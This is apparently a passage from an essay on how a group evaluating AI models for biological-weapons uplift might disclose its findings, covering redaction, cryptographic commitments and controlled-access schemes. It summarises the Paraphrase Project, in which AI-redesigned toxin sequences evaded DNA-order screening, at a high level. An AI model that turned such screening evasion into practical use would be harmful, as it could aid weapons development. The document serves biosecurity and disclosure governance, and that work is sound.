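This answer works only if someone is available to do the confidential review. Their pilot would take at most five papers per conference cycle, with a panel of five to seven people spending a total of 40 to 60 hours on each. One specialist could handle less sensitive papers, but anything on weapons uplift would need the full panel. They expect to raise the limit later and to pass some papers to partner organisations. Until then, a group with sound evidence could end up in tier 3, with a narrower claim, only because nobody had time to review the evidence.

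Two objections are that companies might not need a conference's approval and that they might publish elsewhere if the rules became stricter. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's inability to satisfy even tier 2 is informative. But companies already publish many of their main safety claims outside conferences, in system cards and risk reports. The rule might therefore affect universities more, because they depend much more on conferences.

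Reviewers could also leak the material or be too close to the companies. The proposed safeguards include access logs, a ban on local copies, and a rule that reviewers withdraw from any case involving a co-author from the past five years. These would help, but Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to serve. In one place they restrict the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, but in an appendix they also allow people from independent evaluation organisations, and industry researchers as non-voting advisers.

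The last objection is that a result from a controlled test may not hold when the public uses the model. The proposed remedy is for authors to state which version they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards and with what uncertainty. Readers can then see the limits of the result, although reporting these details doesn't make it apply more widely.

An invented submission in another appendix shows what confidential readers could add. It claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel accepts the claim but notes that the automatic judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and that the submission didn't allow for this. At the same rate, about 192 of the 2,400 labels would be in doubt.

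### Who gains from the missing text

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if the knowledge is new to them and there is an effective fix that is easy to spread.

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can write a fix within weeks and millions of computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

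Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is more like the locks than like software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that are hard to change. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and in 2020 their main concern was text generators that could write fake news. They also deliberately leave out the scientific benefits of openness, so their conclusion doesn't contradict that of Vishwarupe and colleagues. A group that publishes less for security reasons can also limit its claims to keep them accurate.

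Their framework gives different answers for different files in the invented release. The defender best placed to act is the model's developer, who can retrain the model or improve its filters after receiving the full text privately. Other people mainly need the warning, and labels by subject and style of prompt are enough to show them where the safeguards fail. The quantities and steps are most useful to an attacker in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", someone capable enough to use a procedure but not to devise it. The benefits of redacting the biological completions therefore outweigh the drawbacks, provided that the developer gets the originals.

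People elsewhere who build safety filters lose more from redaction because they need examples of dangerous text. A filter trained on a redacted file might learn to recognise the placeholders instead. Labels don't help them, so they would need controlled access to the unredacted outputs.

Shevlane and Dafoe also tell authors to disregard the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that the literature already contains most of it. If every group reasoned this way, none would hold anything back. They suggest asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is persuasive when authors are guessing what rivals may do, but less so when the sentence they might redact is already in a standard textbook.

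### Substitutes for the missing text

#### Harmless parallel tasks

The group can write a second set of scenarios with the same structure as the dangerous ones but about subjects such as baking bread or repairing a bicycle. It can publish everything from this set, including the prompts, completions, critical details and scores. Readers can then rerun the model and the scoring, and judge whether an answer marked L3 is complete.

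The bread set can't be used to measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, since the model has no reason to refuse a request for bread. It may also be easier to grade, so the group should publish how often the grader agrees with human readers on each set. If the grader agrees with people on 91% of dangerous completions and 92% of harmless ones, a reader who finds the bread labels fair has some reason to trust the labels on the dangerous completions. If the figures are 91% and 99%, the bread set is too easy to be a good test of the grader.

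Evaluations that use web search need another kind of substitute, because web pages change and a later run may find different ones. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, one Anthropic evaluation used a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents, verified by people, to make the work reproducible. The group could do the same on a smaller scale by saving a few hundred pages about baking and having the model search only those.

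#### Scoring by the data holder

A critic who distrusts the grader can send the group a different scoring program. The group runs it on the unredacted completions and returns the totals. For example, the critic might believe the grader wrongly counts temperatures that appear only in warnings. If the critic's program counts 440 detailed completions instead of 470, the grader did make that error, but the finding still holds. If it counts only 200, the group needs to publish a correction.

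Returning only totals isn't enough to keep the text private. A hostile program could search for the oven temperature and report 220 as its "total". The group should read the code before running it, and refuse to run it if it's too complicated to read. It should also try the code on bread records first and keep the computer offline. It should limit the number of runs, because overlapping totals or averages can expose a single record.

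#### A statement from an outside reader

STREAM, the reporting checklist, allows a third party to read the sensitive details and vouch for them. In September 2026 Anthropic had an outside microbiologist, former Centers for Disease Control and Prevention director Susan Monarez, review its report on suspected attempts to use its models for biological weapons before publication. The New York Times reported the review in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Monarez said the findings provided real-world evidence for concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI in this way.

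Such a statement is more useful if it lists what the expert read, because an expert can find a report's reasoning sound without reading the original chats to confirm that they contain what the report describes. The invented group's outside reader might write: "I read 60 withheld completions and 100 of the 410 redacted ones, chosen at random. I agreed with the severity level for 151 of the 160."

### Publishing a hash of the original file

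All these substitutes require trust that the group hasn't quietly changed its private file. A cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any size, makes such changes detectable. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string.

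The group publishes a hash of the original file with its paper. An auditor who receives the file two years later can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since publication.

This simple version can reveal the detail that the group removed. Suppose the original record reads "The oven unlocks with the code" followed by four digits, and the public copy replaces the digits with [NUMBER]. The group also publishes a hash of the original sentence. There are only 10,000 four-digit codes, so a reader can put each one into the sentence, calculate the hash and compare the result with the published hash. At a million guesses a second, this takes a hundredth of a second at most.

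More missing details make guessing slower but not necessarily safe. If a reader can narrow each of the nine figures in the bread recipe to 50 plausible values, the number of combinations is:

50⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵

At a billion guesses a second, which one graphics card can manage, trying them all takes about 23 days.

The solution is to add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and to keep that value secret:

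```
published hash = SHA-256(secret random value + original text)
```

If the secret value is 256 random bits, a reader testing the code 0000 would also have to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ possible values was used. This raises the number of combinations from 10,000 to about 10⁸¹, far too many for any computer to try. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, because the group can't later substitute a different text and nobody can work out the text in the meantime. An auditor needs both the original text and the secret value to verify it.

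The group should not publish the random value it adds before hashing, because a reader who had it would again need only 10,000 guesses. Password storage is different. Websites normally keep the random value, which programmers often call a "salt", in the same database as the hash.

One commitment for the whole private file is enough if auditors will always receive the whole file. If they may receive single records, each record needs its own commitment and its own secret value. If all the records shared one value, an auditor who received it with one record could use it to check guesses about the redacted text in the others. The group should store the values with the originals and back them up, because without them nobody can check the commitments.

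A matching hash doesn't show that the text came from the model or that the labels are fair. The group could have edited or deleted completions before calculating the hash. To leave less room for this, the group can publish one commitment to its prompts before the evaluation starts and another to the raw completions as soon as the run ends, before anyone has graded them. An auditor could then tell if the group had dropped prompts that gave dull results or rewritten a completion after seeing its score.

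## Giving vetted researchers the unredacted material

An auditor can't check a commitment without the original file, and people who build safety filters can't train them on placeholders. The invented group therefore needs a way to share its full completions with them. In 2012 the US government looked for such a channel for the bird flu papers but didn't find one in time. A paper on AI-designed toxins had one when it was published in 2025.

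### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order check each order against known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether someone could use freely available AI tools to get past these checks. He was preparing for a workshop with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and David Baker, a protein designer at the University of Washington. They used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the new sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute the paper describing this.

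The team kept the weakness secret, as computer security researchers do with an unpatched flaw. They worked for ten months with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations to test and patch the screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the patches are now in use worldwide. The patched software caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences, but nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

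The team then spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that people could build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the team was trying to stop malicious people from reproducing it.

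Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published their paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after arranging controlled access to the data and code through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The data and code are in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

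An endowment pays to store and distribute the material and run the scheme in perpetuity. Microsoft doesn't say how large the endowment is. No figures on requests, approvals or refusals seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many people have applied or whether the committee is strict or slow.

The work involved is easier to estimate. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a small, unnamed organisation. It is probably IBBIS, since both held the same kind of material from the same kind of study. The organisation expected to spend staff time verifying each user, and possibly to pay legal fees for agreements and export controls. Its files included a record of which sequences the screening had caught and missed. That record needs protecting for the same reason as the invented group's accuracy ratings.

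IBBIS isn't entirely independent of the study, because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper. A scientist who wants to show that the paper is wrong has to apply to an organisation with a stake in it. The expert committee may be a sufficient safeguard, but a group that copies the scheme should let someone outside the project decide on requests from its critics.

### Four arrangements for a smaller team

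The invented group can't endow a non-profit, but it has cheaper options.

#### A gated dataset

On Hugging Face, the owner of a dataset can make visitors log in, share their contact details and accept terms before they download it. Setting this up takes minutes and costs little or nothing. The owner can approve each request by hand or let the site approve everyone automatically.

Automatic approval verifies little more than that the applicant has an account, since anyone can type a professor's name and a plausible purpose into the form. Manual approval is better only if someone checks the answers, for instance by writing to the applicant at an address on the university's website rather than the one on the form. Once approved, the user has a copy and can pass it on.

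A gate suits material that would do limited harm if it leaked. It's a poor choice for the 60 completions that the group withheld.

#### Access by email

Researchers can also write to the group and ask for the files. One foundation that Carter and Butchello interviewed shares biological datasets this way. Partners email the foundation, then get a username, a password and an access key. The foundation has mostly dealt with people it already knows, so it hasn't needed formal checks. It still spent significant time and legal fees working out its licensing.

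Email works well for ten requests from familiar laboratories. When a stranger writes, the result depends on how carefully one busy person looks them up, and a critic at an unfamiliar university may wait longer than a friend of the authors. If a doctoral student answers the requests and then graduates, new requests may go unanswered, or a successor may approve people without knowing what the student used to check. The group should use a shared address, name two people to run it, and write down its criteria before the first request arrives.

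#### An institutional host

Some repositories can take over both storing the material and vetting the researchers who request it. ImmPort, a US repository for immunology data, requires applicants for its controlled studies to verify their identity, submit their intended use for review by federal employees, and sign an agreement. SOMAR, a social-media archive at the University of Michigan, asks applicants for ethics-review documents and CVs, and lets people use its most sensitive datasets only inside a secure virtual environment.

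A host may charge for storage and takes time to decide on access requests. The committee at FITBIR, a repository for brain-injury research, takes about ten business days, according to FITBIR's *Access Data*. Biohub may take up to 30 days, according to its *Request for Research Access*, a form for requesting the use of restricted sequences on a biology AI platform.

ImmPort and FITBIR mainly protect the people in their data, so their committees may not include anyone who can judge whether an applicant might misuse a dangerous procedure. The invented group should ask about this before depositing anything. Strict rules can also exclude people with good reasons to apply. FaceBase, a repository for research on the face and skull, accepts requests only from permanent staff at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdocs can't apply, though they often do the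 analysis.

#### Sending code to the data

In a trusted research environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. In the strictest systems, they never see the records. OpenSAFELY, which holds health records in England, is a well-known example. The invented group could handle any outside analysis as it would a critic's scoring program, by reading the code before running it offline. A person would check the output for operational detail before the group releases it.

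Nobody outside the group gets a copy of the text, which largely prevents onward sharing, but whoever checks the results needs enough skill to spot text hidden in them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) concede in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that running such a system well is expensive. They want the US Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

Some research needs more access than these restrictions allow. A virologist who doubts that a completion is dangerous has to read it. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar people from removing the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, since a model may memorise the data. A team that trained a safety filter on the completions then couldn't use it elsewhere. The group holding the completions could make an exception for a small classifier after testing what it had memorised.

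Bloomfield and colleagues also prefer that these environments store embeddings instead of raw genetic sequences where possible. This is a sensible extra precaution inside a locked system, but it doesn't justify releasing the embeddings, because Kreuer and colleagues reconstructed short DNA sequences from averaged embeddings.

### How much to check each applicant

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. The framework covers AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins. Its checks depend on how much the tool could help with misuse and how the user gets access to it. Someone who downloads the full model can copy it and remove its safeguards. An API, which passes requests to a model on the developer's computers, prevents both and lets the developer watch for unusual requests.

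| Risk level of the tool | Who can download the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

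Each level of vetting has its own checks for legitimacy. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must have a legitimate reason for access, the user also has a video call or shows government identification, and the developer looks for publications or other signs that the person works in science. If access requires a specific project, the user shows evidence such as a grant, and the developer may contact someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

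The invented group could adapt the table by applying the full-model requirements to copies of the completions and the API requirements to the code-to-data system. If it put the 60 withheld completions at level 4, anyone who wanted a copy would have to show that their project needs them. Someone who only wanted to run a new grader on them would have to give a good reason and pass an identity check.

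Carter and Butchello warn that these checks tend to favour well-funded, established institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They accept a reasonable explanation in place of some of the usual credentials. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than a program to make the decision. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to give their names because they fear their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

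The framework draws on contributions from more than 30 experts and on six case studies, but Carter and Butchello didn't test whether its checks stop anyone. They call the checks guidance and expect developers to adapt them. Companies that sell DNA already go further with risky orders, often asking for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

### Biosecurity data levels

Carter and Butchello focus mainly on finished tools. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting the data that developers use to train those tools into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), with progressively stricter controls. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, reports that some of them also put the proposal forward in *Science* on 5 February 2026.

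| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
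| BDL-3 | Traits such as how easily a virus spreads, in families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant worse than known natural viruses, in families that could cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, inside a trusted research environment with further monitoring |

The evidence that data matters this much comes from two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks about viruses. Some of the paper's authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it improved. This supports controlling the data, but it also shows that leaving data out of a public model gives limited protection while other people can still get the data and train the model on it.

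Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and assume that a model needs data on what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence, to learn the most worrying skills. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and if that approach works broadly, the levels will need revising. The controls would apply only to new data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing data quickly saves lives then.

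A file of chatbot completions doesn't fit the BDL scheme. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the concern wasn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Read literally, the table would put a complete written procedure at BDL-0, because it isn't one of the listed kinds of data. The group shouldn't take that as permission to publish. It can grade the text by BioDisclose's levels and use the BDLs only for any virus data in the same release.

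The proposed rules for decisions are easier to adopt. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months over requests for genetic data, and that scientists find some refusals arbitrary and hard to appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines, clear criteria and appeals to a neutral body. The invented group could promise an answer within 30 days and ask a colleague at another university to hear appeals.

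### Whether controlled access hurts academic careers

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* draws on its author's experience on academic promotion and tenure committees. It reports that these committees reward publications, open code and openly released models, and that it took years to get them to value anything beyond publications. Most still wouldn't count a controlled release as a meaningful contribution. Academics would also have to pay for hosting, possibly for many years. A young researcher who follows the NTI framework could therefore do more work and get less credit.

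Journals can help by publishing papers whose most sensitive material is under controlled access, as *Science* did with the Paraphrase Project's paper. But that was one paper, backed by Microsoft, and a US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that very few journals would publish results from a model it couldn't release. To address the cost of managing access, Carter and Butchello want funders to give free or cheap computing to developers who do it properly. They also suggest platforms that let developers track the use of their tools. A record of 40 approved research teams might impress a promotion committee, but they offer no evidence that any committee has given credit for such a record.

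Others argue that controls can increase openness. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes US biological data as highly siloed and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could release models more freely if the most dangerous training data were controlled. These benefits would go to science as a whole and would do little for a researcher who is due for promotion next year.

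The objection is weaker for a group like the invented one, because most of the release stays public. The group still gets credit for its paper, code, scores and bread tasks. It could also give the restricted completions a public page with a permanent identifier, so others can cite them. The objection is strongest for people whose main product is a model or dataset that they can't release at all.

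### What the access agreement should say

Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* lists the usual subjects of data use agreements, including approved uses, storage, transfers and what happens to the data afterward. An agreement for AI research also has to cover activations. If it mentions only "the completions", a user could compute activations from them and share the activations without breaking the agreement.

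One model from medical research is the ABCD Study (2026), which follows children's brain development in the United States. It asks institutions to attest that they meet a recognised security standard or have a plan to address the gaps. Institutions that can't do so may not download the records or any individual-level data derived from them, and have to do all their analysis where the data is held. For the invented group, the equivalent of that derived data would be the vectors from a single completion.

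Time limits matter because every copy can leak. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of leaking per year, independently of the others. If 30 people keep copies for five years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

If ten people keep copies for one year, it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

The 1% is invented, but the group can lower the total by approving fewer copies and making them expire. A workable agreement would contain these terms:

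1. The restricted material includes prompts, completions, transcripts, activations, embeddings, attention caches and gradients. It also includes anything made from them that could reveal or reproduce the text, such as notes, reconstructed passages and fine-tuned weights.
2. The user's institution signs, not just the user. Carter and Butchello suggest a signature instead of a click for riskier tools.
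3. Only named people may use the material, for a stated project. The institution keeps a list of everyone with current or recently ended access, as USEWOD, a collection of web-use data, requires. Students can be on the list if a supervisor signs for them.
4. Nobody shares a login or passes the material on. A collaborator elsewhere applies separately.
5. The material stays on encrypted machines that the institution controls. Users don't upload it to hosted models or open it on a computer with an AI coding assistant. An institution that can't meet this condition sends code instead.
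6. Users may try to recover text from activations, or train a model on the material, only with written permission. The group decides in advance whether the resulting programs and weights can leave.
7. Users may publish any conclusion, including that the group's labels are wrong. The group has 14 days to point out operational detail in a draft and can't veto anything else.
8. Users report a leak or unauthorised access within 24 hours, the limit that Project Data Sphere, a platform for sharing research data, sets.
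9. Access lasts one year, and users can apply to renew it. When it ends, they delete the text, activations, other derived files and backups, and confirm this in writing. Averages over hundreds of completions can stay if they don't expose a single record.
10. The group answers requests within 30 days, gives reasons for refusals and names an outsider who hears appeals.
11. A named institution takes over if the group dissolves. Someone reviews the restrictions every two years and publishes whatever no longer needs them.
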